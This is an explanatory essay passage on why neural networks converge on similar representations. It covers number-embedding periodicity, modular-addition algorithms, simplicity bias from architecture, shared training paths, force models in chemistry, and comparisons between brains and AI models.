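The most thorough example concerns how language models represent the whole numbers from 0 to 999. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied their embeddings, the lists of values that a network looks up for each token before it does anything else. Llama 3's tokenizer gives each of these numbers its own token, so there are 1,000 embeddings to compare in each model.

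The researchers looked for repeating patterns with a Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves and measures the strength of each. If one value in the embedding is high for 0, 10, 20 and 30 and low in between, it repeats every ten numbers, and the transform has a spike at period 10. A value that is high for even numbers and low for odd ones gives a spike at period 2.

Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined that was trained on natural text. These included transformers from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, several language models with other architectures, and two older methods, GloVe and FastText, that only assign embeddings to words. The researchers also counted how often each of 1,000 numbers occurred in the corpus, without using a model, and the counts had spikes at the same periods. This is probably because people write round numbers such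 as 50 and 200 more often than their neighbours.

A spike does not guarantee that a network can easily use the pattern. To test this, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that can only weight the values in an embedding and add them up. The probe had to name the remainder after dividing a number by the period. At period 10 the remainder is the last digit, so the right answer for 347 is 7. They scored it with

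score = 100 × (accuracy − 1/T) ÷ (1 − 1/T)

where T is the period. A probe that guesses scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. At period 10, a probe that is right 87% of the time scores about 86.

For the controlled comparison, Fu and colleagues trained models with around 300 million parameters (weights) on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. At period 10, the probe scored 85 for a transformer and 78 for Gated DeltaNet, a newer design that carries a running memory from token to token. The probe did no better than chance for an LSTM, an older design that also has a running memory, although the LSTM's spike at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

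### Why a spike is necessary but not sufficient

Fu and colleagues proved that a linear probe cannot work without some Fourier power at the period being probed, or at the shorter waves that fit evenly into it. For a period of 10, without that power, numbers ending in 3 have the same average embedding as numbers ending in 7, so the probe cannot separate them. But a spike in Fourier power only requires the averages to differ, while the probe also needs individual numbers to stay close to their group's average.

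Their illustration places each number on a line:

position = 5 × (last digit) + B × (the number without its last digit)

If B is 0.03, the numbers 3, 13 and 23 are at 15, 15.03 and 15.06, while every number ending in 4 is at 20 or just above. The ten last-digit groups are separate, and the probe is almost always right. If B is 31, the same three numbers are at 15, 46 and 77, and 14 and 21 fall between them, at 51 and 67. Numbers with the same last digit are scattered along the whole line, and the probe is barely better than guessing. Yet the power at period 10 is the same in both cases, because the average position rises by 5 with each step in the last digit.

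The LSTM had the second problem. Its embeddings for numbers with the same last digit varied so much that the variation obscured the periodic pattern.

This matters for any claim that models converge, because a researcher who looked only at the spikes would conclude that the LSTM and the transformer had learned the same thing.

### Changing the data, then the design

To find out which features of the data mattered, Fu and colleagues kept the transformer and its Muon optimiser but changed what the model could learn from the text. Some versions limited how many tokens or numbers the model could connect, while others replaced the numbers.

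| Change | What the model loses | Probe score at period 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 85 |
| At most 8 numbers in each segment | Some links between numbers | 77 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | Broad context | 72 |
| At most 2 numbers in each segment | Most links between numbers | 53 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | Most context | 52 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | Nearly all context | 47 |
| 1 number in each segment | All links between numbers | 45 |
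| Windows of 2 tokens | All context except one neighbouring token | 41 |
| Numbers replaced by a run of numbers from other documents | The link between a number and its surrounding text | 29 |
| Each number replaced by a random draw with the same overall frequencies | Everything except how often each number occurs | Chance |

The spikes remained after every change, even the random draw, so frequencies alone are enough to produce them. The usable structure depends on several kinds of information, and only the random draw removed all of it. That structure seems to help with arithmetic. When the researchers trained two of these models further on six- and nine-digit addition, the model first trained on the original text learned much faster than the one first trained on randomly drawn numbers.

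The optimiser's effect depended on the architecture. Muon gave a higher score than the more common AdamW for the transformer (85 against 72) and Gated DeltaNet (78 against 70), but a slightly lower one for Mamba-2 (77 against 80). The LSTM was trained with AdamW, so its chance-level score should be compared with the transformer's 72, which is still a large gap.

The LSTM also had fewer weights than the transformer and lacked some of its other components, so swapping one for the other changed several things at once. A cleaner experiment added only residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, to the LSTM. Its score rose from chance to 39 at period 10, and to 85 at period 2. Residual connections therefore explain only part of the difference between the two designs.

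### Base ten is a human convention

Of the five candidate causes, the spikes best fit a common source, in this case the decimal system used in almost all modern text rather than one particular corpus. The number 340 is divisible by 10 in any notation, but ten stands out from seven or twelve because of how people count. A feature can therefore appear in every language model and still reflect a human habit. The usable structure also points to constraint, since the same data produced it in some designs and not in others.

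Experiments with pure arithmetic support this reading. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on addition alone. When the numbers had up to nine digits, the tokenizer split them into groups of three. If the last groups are 456 and 789, for example, the network has to output 245 and carry 1. The sum wraps around at 1,000, which is divisible by 2, 5 and 10, and in every run the network developed Fourier spikes at those periods and probes for them were near-perfect. When each number fitted into a single token, no sum had to wrap around. The probes then stayed near chance, and the Fourier patterns varied with the optimiser and the seed.

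The team then trained networks on six-digit addition in other bases. In base 10, the probes were perfect at periods 2, 5 and 10, and in base 15 at periods 3, 5 and 15. Base 16 produced no usable structure. Fu and colleagues suggest that a network can split base-10 addition into separate problems for 2 and 5, and base-15 addition into problems for 3 and 5, while 16 has no factors that allow such a split. This is plausible, but the failure is surprising because you can still tell from the last digit in base 16 whether a number is even. Testing bases 9 and 25, which have the same limitation, would be a good check.

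Some large models have also learned remainders that are not obvious from decimal notation. At period 7, the probe scored 84 for DeepSeek-V3 but stayed at chance for Llama 3 8B and most of the smaller models. DeepSeek-V3 may have learned arithmetic in a way that depends less on notation. But it differs from the other models in size, data and design, so this comparison cannot establish why it scored higher.

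The next test is to retrain on ordinary text in another base. Fu and colleagues do not report this experiment, so the design and predictions here are inferred from these results. Converting the numbers alone would change very little. When each number is a single token, the model gets no information about its digits, so writing 50 as 42 in base 12 only renames the token. Researchers would also have to change which quantities the text mentions, so that multiples of 12 became the common round numbers, and split longer numbers into groups of base-12 digits. The spikes would almost certainly move, because they depend on how often each number appears. The probe would be more informative. If it began to work at periods 3, 4 and 12 and failed at 5 and 10, the usable structure would also depend on the convention. If it still worked at 5 and 10, something besides notation would have to explain it.

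### The clock and the pizza

Very different systems developed the same pattern in their number embeddings. Research on modular addition at first seemed to show the opposite. In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so on a 12-hour clock 10 + 5 = 3. Neel Nanda and colleagues had found a transformer that solved such problems by placing each number on a circle and adding the angles.

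Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on a clock with 59 hours and reported a second method, the "pizza" algorithm. It takes the point halfway between the two numbers instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, pairs that add up to 4 include 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 10 and 6. Their midpoints all lie on the line through 2 and 8, so the network can find the sum by working out which line, or pair of pizza slices, the midpoint is in. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8 but a different sum. Networks compensate for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

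The clock method requires multiplication, which a transformer can do with attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token contributes. The pizza method needs only absolute values, which ordinary layers compute easily. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention from zero to full and found that networks switched sharply from pizza to clock as it increased. Wider networks switched at a higher setting. Many networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task placed the numbers on circles, while others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves.

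McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in the later paper *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clock and pizza are versions of one algorithm, related to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem shows how a few remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The networks do something similar but less exact. Each circle has its own frequency, which sets the order of the numbers around it. Each circle narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the correct answer is the one that fits all the circles. The number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of hours.

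In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues then reanalysed a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong's team had published. When they studied all the neurons with the same frequency together, they found that both networks arranged their inputs in nearly the same disc. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave the same result. One design that received the two numbers side by side formed a doughnut instead, but flattening it in the right direction produces the disc.

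This is good evidence that the networks don't learn two unrelated algorithms, especially since it includes the original networks. But it covers only modular addition, and the networks are still not identical. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the choice of frequencies to the initialization. Several frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and which one dominates depends on its initial strength and on how well its waves happened to line up. The general method recurs, but the frequencies depend on the seed, much as Lenski's populations all evolved to grow faster but rarely shared the same mutations.

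### Strong and weak universality

A similar dispute concerns a harder task. There are 120 ways to shuffle five objects, and doing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as a single shuffle. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to name that single shuffle. Each shuffle can be written as a matrix, a table of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices combines their shuffles. Several sets of matrices work, and some sets have larger matrices than others. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that every network multiplied such matrices, but that networks differed in which sets they used. Across 50 seeds, most networks used two sets, some used more, and none used the set with the largest matrices.

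They call this weak universality, meaning that networks share a general method but implement it somewhat arbitrarily. Their evidence is against strong universality, which would require the same features and circuits in every network.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same setup but disagreed even about which method the networks used. They found that the networks sorted shuffles into sets called cosets, such as all the shuffles that move the first object to third place, and combined that information. They found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, and most of the earlier evidence fitted the coset explanation equally well.

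In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argue that both teams described individual neurons correctly but did not explain how the neurons work together. They tested their explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each of 100 networks. For 55 of them, the guaranteed accuracy averaged 92%. The explanation had problems in the other 45 and clearly did not hold in some of them. These disagreements show that researchers can control every ingredient in a retraining study and still disagree about whether two networks learned the same thing.

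### Do two AI scientists find the same theory?

Physics is a better place to look for world structure than shuffling. In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025; a different Fu) trained networks to predict the motion of simple systems and then examined what kind of theory each had found. Physicists can derive the motion of a pendulum from its Hamiltonian, usually kinetic plus potential energy, or from its Lagrangian, usually kinetic minus potential energy. The networks could learn either of these, or something else, by combining 172 mathematical terms.

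The researchers trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their seed. They started with a weight on a spring, then added a pendulum, gravity and three more systems one at a time. On the spring and the pendulum, over 90% of the networks learned something like a Hamiltonian. As the researchers added the harder systems, the networks shifted toward the Lagrangian and relied on fewer terms. This fits Huh and colleagues' argument that more tasks leave fewer workable solutions.

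But the researchers' choice of coordinates largely determined which theory the networks settled on. They described each system by its position and velocity, which suits the Lagrangian. The Hamiltonian uses momentum, which is no longer proportional to velocity in the harder systems. Fu, Liu and Tegmark acknowledge that the Hamiltonian could not fit the data well in these coordinates, so the shift is not very surprising. Because both theories describe the same physics, the networks' agreement on one partly reflects how people wrote down the data, as do the spikes at period 10. All the main runs also used one architecture, so the study provides little evidence about whether differently built networks would agree.

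### A protocol for retraining

Before training, researchers should decide how detailed the similarity has to be and choose at least two measures of it, such as a Fourier spectrum and a probe. They should also apply the measures to the raw data and to an untrained network, because a pattern that appears in either can be explained without learning.

The next step is to retrain, changing only the seed. Three seeds are too few to find uncommon solutions. If one run in ten reaches a different solution, three runs will miss it 73% of the time, and it takes 29 runs to reduce that risk below 5%. About 30 small networks per condition is therefore a reasonable minimum. For models too expensive to train that often, researchers can run the full experiment at a small scale and confirm the main result with a few larger runs.

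Researchers should then change one ingredient at a time and compare networks that perform about equally well, since a network that learned less may differ for that reason alone. They should also test promising changes in combination. For example, AdamW produced better number representations than Muon in Mamba-2 but worse ones in the transformer, so an experiment with only one of these architectures would have wrongly suggested that one optimizer is better in general.

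| Candidate cause | What to change | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| World structure | First the corpus, notation and architecture, then the facts themselves, for example in a simulated world | The similarity survives the first changes and follows the facts when they change |
| Common sources | The corpus, tokenizer, starting weights or teacher | The similarity weakens or moves with the source |
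| Constraint | The architecture or optimiser, with the same data | The similarity changes although the data did not |
| Shared targets | The reward or the post-training examples | The similarity follows the new target |
| Chance or artefact | The measure, the test inputs and the seed | The similarity disappears under another reasonable measure or in most new runs |

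## Finding what architecture and optimiser make likely

Retraining can show that a design matters, as it did when an LSTM learned no usable last digits from the same text that a transformer learned them from, but it doesn't explain why. Part of the explanation is that, before training starts, the architecture determines which functions a network can compute and how many settings of the weights produce each one. A function here is a complete rule for turning inputs into outputs. If a million settings produce one function and a single setting produces another, training will probably find the first. Networks with the same architecture may therefore agree about something that none of them learned from the data.

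### Counting the functions of a tiny network

The effect appears even in a network small enough to count by hand. Suppose a network has two inputs, each 0 or 1. Two neurons read both inputs, and an output neuron reads those two neurons. Each neuron multiplies what it receives by two weights, adds a third number and outputs 1 if the total is above zero, or 0 otherwise. If each of these nine numbers can be −1, 0 or 1, the network has 3⁹, or 19,683, possible settings. Between them, they produce all 16 possible functions of two inputs:

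| What the network computes | Functions of this kind | Settings for each function |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1 | 11,458 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 5,100 |
| A copy of one input, or its opposite | 4 | 269–273 |
| One answer for a single input pair, the other answer for the remaining three | 8 | 139–295 |
| Whether the two inputs are the same, or whether they differ | 2 | 10–12 |

An even split would give each function about 1,230 settings, but the two constant functions account for 84% of all settings. A constant output is easy to get because the earlier neurons have no effect when both of the output neuron's weights are zero. To detect whether the inputs differ, the first two neurons have to compute different things and the output neuron has to combine their results correctly. The ranking by simplicity is only rough, since some functions in the fourth row have slightly more settings than a plain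 copy.

Now suppose the training data cover three of the four input pairs, with the answer 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1). Two functions fit these examples. 281 settings compute "at least one input is 1" and 10 compute "exactly one input is 1", so a setting drawn at random from those that fit will compute the first function 97% of the time. Most networks chosen this way would therefore agree that the answer for (1, 1) is 1, although the data contain no information about that pair.

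Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis did the same kind of count by sampling in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018). Their network had seven inputs and two layers of 40 neurons, and there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions of seven inputs. They drew random weights up to 10 billion times and recorded which function each draw produced. The most common functions were all simple, meaning that a compression program could describe their outputs briefly. They estimated that the most common function was about 10³⁹ times as likely as the least common, but they got this figure by extending a fitted curve far beyond anything they could sample.

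They argue that this bias explains why networks with more weights than training examples still do well on new examples. The argument depends on the assumption that training is about equally likely to reach any setting of the weights that fits the data. Gradient descent does not draw settings at random, so that assumption needs evidence. Later work found that functions common under random sampling were about as common after training.

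### The same argument in biology

Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, put the argument in a general form. If a fixed rule turns random inputs into outputs, the probability of an output x is at most roughly

2^(−aK(x) − b)

where K(x) is the length of the shortest description of x, which the researchers estimate by compression, and a and b depend on the rule. If a is 1, an output that takes ten more bits to describe has a ceiling 1,024 times lower. The formula sets only an upper limit, so a simple output can also be rare.

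One of their examples is RNA, a molecule whose sequence of chemical letters determines how it folds. Half of all 55-letter sequences fold into fewer than 0.1% of the possible shapes. The bound also worked for a model of daily biological rhythms and a model of financial trading, but it requires the rule to be simple. When Dingle and colleagues used a table of random numbers as the rule, some outputs were still far more common than others, but the common ones were no simpler than the rest. By the same reasoning, two networks that share an arbitrary component could become alike in ways that reflect only that component.

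If some variants arise more often than others, that bias can shape evolution even when selection doesn't favour any of them. In *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) simulated the evolution of shapes that assemble themselves from square tiles. They rewarded shapes made of exactly 16 tiles and gave all 13,079,255 of them the same fitness. The 17 most symmetric shapes still made up about 30% of the outcomes. A symmetric shape repeats the same parts, so it needs fewer instructions, which means more genomes produce it. Real protein complexes show a similar preference for symmetry.

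Losos's test for constraint is to check whether the missing alternatives can arise at all. It is practical here because researchers can list every alternative, which they usually can't do for larger organisms. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports the same bias towards simplicity in biomorphs, the computer-drawn figures Richard Dawkins used to illustrate evolution, but cautions that clear evidence from real embryos will be harder to get. Johnston and colleagues also think the bias may be weak in traits that many genes affect. Selection can work against it too. In a reply to two critics, Johnston and colleagues accept that asymmetry in brains may be useful, and predict that early forms in a lineage should be simpler than later ones because rarer variants take longer to appear.

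### Networks that have learned nothing

If the bias exists before training, researchers should be able to find it in untrained networks. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave small networks random weights, fed them a grid of input values and plotted the outputs as a greyscale picture. A simple function gives a smooth picture, while a complex one looks like static. The team measured complexity by how quickly the output varied from point to point, what kind of polynomial was needed to describe it, and how well it compressed. The three measures largely agreed.

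The complexity of the functions depended heavily on the activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's total input into its output. The most popular one, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Nearly all random ReLU networks computed simple functions, regardless of the number of layers or the size of the weights. With other activation functions, such as sine waves, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Residual connections, which had made the last digit partly usable in an LSTM, pushed networks towards simple functions. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention does, pushed them towards complex ones. The number of neurons in a layer made no difference.

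Simplicity bias therefore depends on the network's design. Teney's team built a network without it, which produced something like white noise when its weights were random. Gradient descent could train this network, but it was practically useless on new examples.

The same components had similar effects in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The team generated 1,000 sequences from untrained copies, each with new random weights. The sequences were fairly repetitive, and how repetitive they were depended on the activation function. Two untrained transformers can therefore resemble each other for reasons unrelated to language. However, most of the evidence in *Neural Redshift* comes from small networks, and complexity is only one aspect of what a network computes.

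### Similarity in the first epoch

Networks become alike early in training. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, audited dozens of vision models. Their main tests used four convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole picture. They trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random seed. To compare two layers, they rotated one network's pattern of activity to fit the other's as closely as possible, then calculated the correlation. Most of the eventual similarity appeared within the first epoch (one pass through the training images), long before accuracy peaked.

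Kapoor and colleagues infer that the similarity comes mainly from the statistics of the images and the biases of the architecture, and much less from the final solution to the task. If they are right, this counts against one argument for the Platonic hypothesis, that networks become alike because few solutions perform well.

The timing alone does not establish this. One pass through ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, covers about 1.28 million pictures. With the common batch size of 256, that is about 5,000 updates, all using the labels, so a network can learn a good deal about the task. The researchers did not determine when during the pass the similarity arose, and they acknowledge that their measures may miss later changes.

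Their other experiments are more informative. Networks that learned from ImageNet without labels showed the same pattern, so the labels cannot be essential, although these networks also shared a training task of a different kind. The inference is well supported for the earliest layers, which were already similar before training because they do little more than pass on a slightly altered image.

It is weaker for deep layers. When the team tested the networks on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and images with scrambled detail, early layers stayed about as similar as before, but deep layers became less similar, especially on the sets where accuracy fell most. The similarity of deep layers is therefore evidently connected to how well the networks do the task. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) compared networks with brain recordings and also found that similarity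 rose before performance did, but in vision models it kept rising throughout training.

A direct test would be to train two networks on the same images, one with the real labels and the other with shuffled labels. If their deep layers still became similar in the first epoch, the images and architecture would be enough to explain the similarity.

### A common path through training

Networks' predictions also improve in much the same order during training. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, trained networks in 2,296 configurations to sort 50,000 small images into ten categories. The configurations differed in architecture, size, optimiser, seed and other settings. The researchers saved each network at about 70 points in training and recorded the probability it gave each category for each image.

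Fully describing one of these snapshots takes 450,000 numbers. Yet a map with only three dimensions preserved 76% of the pattern of distances between the snapshots, and one with 50 dimensions preserved 98%. The networks had followed nearly the same path from uniform guessing towards the right answers. Large networks moved along it faster than small ones, and even networks that the team had first trained on random labels soon joined it. Architecture affected the path most, followed by the optimiser, while the seed had very little effect.

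One might suppose that the networks were too inflexible to take any other path, but large networks can fit even random labels. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025), in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, attribute the path mainly to the data. Pictures vary a great deal along a few dimensions and much less along each of the others, and the same is true of text and sound. The researchers studied linear models, which only weight their inputs and add them up but follow a similar path. In these models, each update multiplies the remaining error along a dimension by

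1 − αλ

where α is the size of the training step and λ measures how much the data vary along that dimension. Suppose α is 0.5 and three dimensions have λ values of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. After ten updates, 0.1% of the error remains along the first, 60% along the second and 95% along the third. Any such model learns the first dimension first, whatever its seed. The starting weights still have some influence, and models stay closer together when those weights are small compared with the ones they have to learn.

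The common path therefore comes from both the data and the optimiser. Gradient descent turns unevenness in the data into an order of learning. This supports the half of Kapoor's inference that concerns input statistics, but it also makes it harder to treat constraint as separate from world structure.

### When ordinary pictures hide a difference

Two classifiers can agree on almost every photograph and still use different categories. An apple usually has an apple's outline, skin and colour, so a classifier that relies on outline and one that relies on skin will give the same answer unless a photograph shows one feature without the other. Such photographs are rare in a random sample. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, distinguish agreement on most cases from agreement on all cases. Ordinary test sets measure only agreement on most cases, so to measure agreement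 on all cases, researchers have to search for inputs on which the classifiers disagree.

The pair designed the multi-resolution classifier whose categories came closer to human ones. It receives copies of each picture at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, each with some noise and a small random shift. This imitates human sight, in which the eyes move constantly and an object may be sharp or blurred. It also combines answers from several layers, because when the final layer has been misled about a picture of a dog, the middle layers often still respond to it as a dog.

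*Convergent abstraction hypothesis* interprets the result as dependence on architecture, but the copies also change what the network learns from. Its categories may be closer to human ones because its input is closer to what people see. Training an ordinary network on the same blurred and noisy copies, one at a time, would help separate these explanations.

How closely the categories match is also uncertain. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) re-examined the design. The original robustness scores are best treated as upper limits, because a weak search for disagreements makes any two sets of categories look alike. The same caution applies to neighbour lists and CKA scores calculated only on ordinary inputs.

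### Does simplicity bias come from the world?

The bias toward simple functions in untrained networks may partly reflect the world, because people chose the components that produce it. Teney and colleagues suggest that ReLU and residual connections became popular because designers kept what worked on real data, in which simple patterns are common. If so, developers selected this constraint for its fit to the world. Networks that share it would be alike partly because learners that favour simple functions do well on real data, as the Platonic hypothesis supposes.

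Both explanations predict the same result on most tasks, but they differ when the simple answer is wrong. If the true rule for the tiny network were "exactly one input is 1", most networks that fitted the three examples would give the same wrong answer on the fourth case, and world structure could not explain that agreement.

Teney's team ran two experiments of this kind. In the first, the correct answer depended on the remainder of a sum, so it switched repeatedly as the sum increased. The task had three versions, which differed in how often the answer switched. ReLU networks fitted the training examples perfectly in each version, but they succeeded on new examples only in the one that switched least often. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three once the researchers adjusted the scale of their inputs. In the second experiment, a coloured band beside each handwritten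 digit gave the same information as the digit throughout training. Networks with a strong simplicity bias relied on the colour, and those with a moderate bias were best at recognising the digit when the colour no longer matched it.

These experiments show that architecture can decide between two rules that fit the data equally well. To find similarity that comes from the world, researchers could compare networks with opposite biases after both have learned the same task. Whatever the networks still share is less likely to come from the architecture. Researchers could also rescale the pictures so that they vary equally along every dimension. According to the formula for linear models, a network would then learn all the dimensions at the same time. If deep networks trained on the rescaled pictures still went through the same stages in the same order, the architecture would explain that order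 better than the uneven structure of the data would.

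## Comparing systems that share little training history

Another way to rule out common sources and shared designs as explanations for similarity is to compare systems that have very few of them, such as an artificial neural network and a brain. The less two systems share in sources and design, the stronger the evidence that a similarity between them comes from the structure of the world.

In an invented example, any two models show a certain similarity 90% of the time if the structure of the world favours it. If the world doesn't favour it, two models trained on the same corpus still show it 80% of the time, and two models that share almost no training history show it 10% of the time. Someone who starts at even odds should be 53% confident that the world favours the similarity after finding it in the related pair (0.9 ÷ 1.7), or 90% confident after finding it in the distant pair instead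 (0.9 ÷ 1.0).

Any two systems in a comparison share something, because people at least choose the inputs used to compare them. A lack of similarity is also hard to interpret, because one of the systems may have learned too little.

### Fifty-nine models of matter

Chemistry is useful for comparing very different models because researchers can describe the same molecule in very different ways. A force model takes the positions of atoms and predicts the energy and the forces between them. A string model takes text in a notation such as SMILES, which writes ethanol as CCO. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared 59 models, including force models, string models, protein models and general language models. That number overstates their variety, because three language models are counted three times each with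 different prompts, and many of the force models are versions of one design.

The main measure was a form of CKA that counts only close neighbours. A second measure, distance correlation, covers all pairs of inputs and largely agreed with the first on small molecules. Force models and string models were less similar to each other than to models of their own type, but more similar to each other than any vision and language models were in Huh's study.

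This is the study's best evidence that models converge because of the structure of the world. The string models learned from databases of molecules without any quantum calculations, and the force models never processed the strings. But the test molecules were small and close to their lowest-energy shapes, so a list of atoms and bonds captures most of what distinguishes them. Even a count of the atoms of each element would group some of the same molecules together, so it would be useful to know how much similarity remains after controlling for these counts.

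On 1,000 materials, force models that predicted energy more accurately were also more similar to the most accurate one, UMA Medium. However, UMA was trained on OMat24, the dataset that supplied the test materials, so other models trained on OMat24 would tend to be both more accurate on this test and more like UMA. Shared training data can't be the whole explanation, because the trend also appeared among models of different sizes from one family, all trained on the same data.

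The results were very different for larger molecules of a kind that most of the force models had not encountered in training. This comparison used information imbalance, which measures how well closeness in one representation predicts closeness in another. On familiar materials, the weaker models contained almost unrelated information. On the unfamiliar molecules, nearly all the models contained the same information and predicted energy poorly. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models were missing the same important features. Two models can therefore be very similar because they have the same gaps in what they learned.

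The likely cause of the similarity also differed between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. On familiar materials, training data mattered more than architecture. An eSEN model trained on OMat24 was more similar to a model with a different architecture trained on OMat24 than to an eSEN model trained on an older dataset, MPtrj. On the unfamiliar molecules, models with the same architecture were the most similar.

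### The approximation behind the data

Force models learn mostly from density functional theory calculations, not laboratory measurements. These calculations estimate a material's energy from its electron density. Nobody knows the exact formula for one part of that energy, so physicists use an approximation called a functional. The most common one for materials is PBE.

Edamadaka's team lists the PBE functional or a close variant for every force model except the three versions of MACE-OFF. MACE-OFF was also the notable exception to the convergence. It predicted the energies of small molecules well, but its representations were not much like those of the other accurate models. The researchers think it settled on a representation that works only for a narrow range of chemistry. Its different functional and its training on organic molecules alone could also explain the difference.

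The seven models in Imperial College London's study have even more in common, because they all depend on closely related calculations. In *Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials*, Li and Walsh (2025) used three models trained on MPtrj and four trained on OMat24. OMat24 builds on MPtrj and other public collections and uses PBE with nearly the same settings (Barroso-Luque, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2024, *Open Materials 2024 (OMat24) Inorganic Materials Dataset and Models*).

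For each of seven models, Li and Walsh described 282,847 atoms by their similarity to 100 reference atoms. In all seven, elements from the same group of the periodic table clustered together, and fluorine, chlorine, bromine and iodine formed a smooth sequence. An untrained network showed no such pattern, so architecture alone cannot explain it.

The models were less similar in detail. The neighbour score was below 0.38 for every pair, and close to zero between the two Orb models and those with rotational symmetry built in. This version of the score divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours across both lists, so 0.38 corresponds to about 55% on the scale Huh's team used. The models also represented the difference between two crystal forms of titanium dioxide in quite different ways.

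Force models share some clear errors. *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning* (2024) found that three of them underestimated energies and forces in the same way, and traced the error to training data in which most atoms were near their resting positions. The OMat24 dataset reduces this error but introduces a different bias, because its calculations start with the atoms' magnetic moments all pointing the same way. Models trained on it therefore usually predict energies for that arrangement, even when another is more stable.

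*UniFFBench* (Mannan, Bihani and colleagues, 2025) compared six force models with measurements of about 1,500 minerals. Even the best models got densities wrong by more than the 2–3% that practical work allows. The errors depended more on what the training data covered than on the modelling method, so agreement between force models does not show that they match nature.

The best source for a direct test of the functional is *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Chorna, Tisi and colleagues, 2025). The team tried to reconstruct one model's representation from another's with a linear formula. An error of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an error of 1 usually means complete failure. Across four models with different designs and data, the average error was 0.66, and the team concludes that each model represents chemistry in its own way. Squaring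 this root-mean-square error gives the share of the variation that the formula misses, about 44%.

Chorna and colleagues also compared two MACE models whose datasets differed only in the functional, PBE or the newer r2SCAN. The error was comparable to the average of 0.31 between MACE models trained on different datasets, so the functional does affect the representation. But 0.31 squared is about 0.1, which means roughly nine-tenths of the variation was preserved. PBE is probably not the main reason that force models are alike, although this test cannot rule out their shared architecture as the reason.

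### Brains and networks

Simony, Grossman and Malach argue in *Brain–machine convergent evolution* (2024) that parallels between brains and networks are informative because the two are different. Brains are made of living cells and do not learn by the procedure used to train networks. The argument is sound for systems that developed separately, but most networks learn from material that people produced.

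The largest comparison, *Alignment between Brains and AI*, used 36 language models and 594 vision models. Four people looked at photographs while functional MRI recorded changes in blood flow in their brains. The vision models processed the same photographs, and the language models processed captions. Models that did better on standard tests tended to have higher CKA scores with the brain recordings. The correlation was 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models.

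Model size could explain some of the trend, because larger models tend to perform better and Gröger's team found that wide layers can raise CKA by chance. *Convergent Evolution across Modalities, Scales and Training Trajectories*, a later presentation of the study by Shen, Zhao and colleagues, controlled for model size. The correlations fell to 0.54 and 0.31, so size accounts for only part of the trend. Four people is a small sample, but the results for different models were almost identical from person to person. Using more varied pictures would probably improve the test more than adding volunteers.

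The result for language models is surprising because they processed only captions, while the people looked at pictures. But each caption records what a person noticed, so it already reflects how a human brain divides up the scene. Language models also learn from text that people wrote, which makes their training a little like distillation with people as the teachers. People influence vision models through the photographs they take and sometimes the labels they add.

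Another problem is that the fitting methods are flexible. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 functional MRI studies, 22 of which fitted a linear formula that predicts brain activity from a model's activity. If a layer has 4,000 neurons, the formula has 4,000 adjustable weights for each point in the brain. Researchers test the formula on new stimuli, which exposes overfitting, but a wide layer still provides more signals to combine into a prediction.

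A reviewed study by Lin and colleagues therefore compared trained language models with untrained ones of the same width and architecture. After subtracting what the untrained models could already predict, the researchers found that larger models were no better, and that training sometimes contributed less as size increased. Other reviewed studies found that some similarity remains after controlling for simpler explanations, such as how well a model predicts the next word. López-Cardona and colleagues consider the overall evidence favourable to the Platonic hypothesis, but Lin's result makes the trend with size much less convincing.

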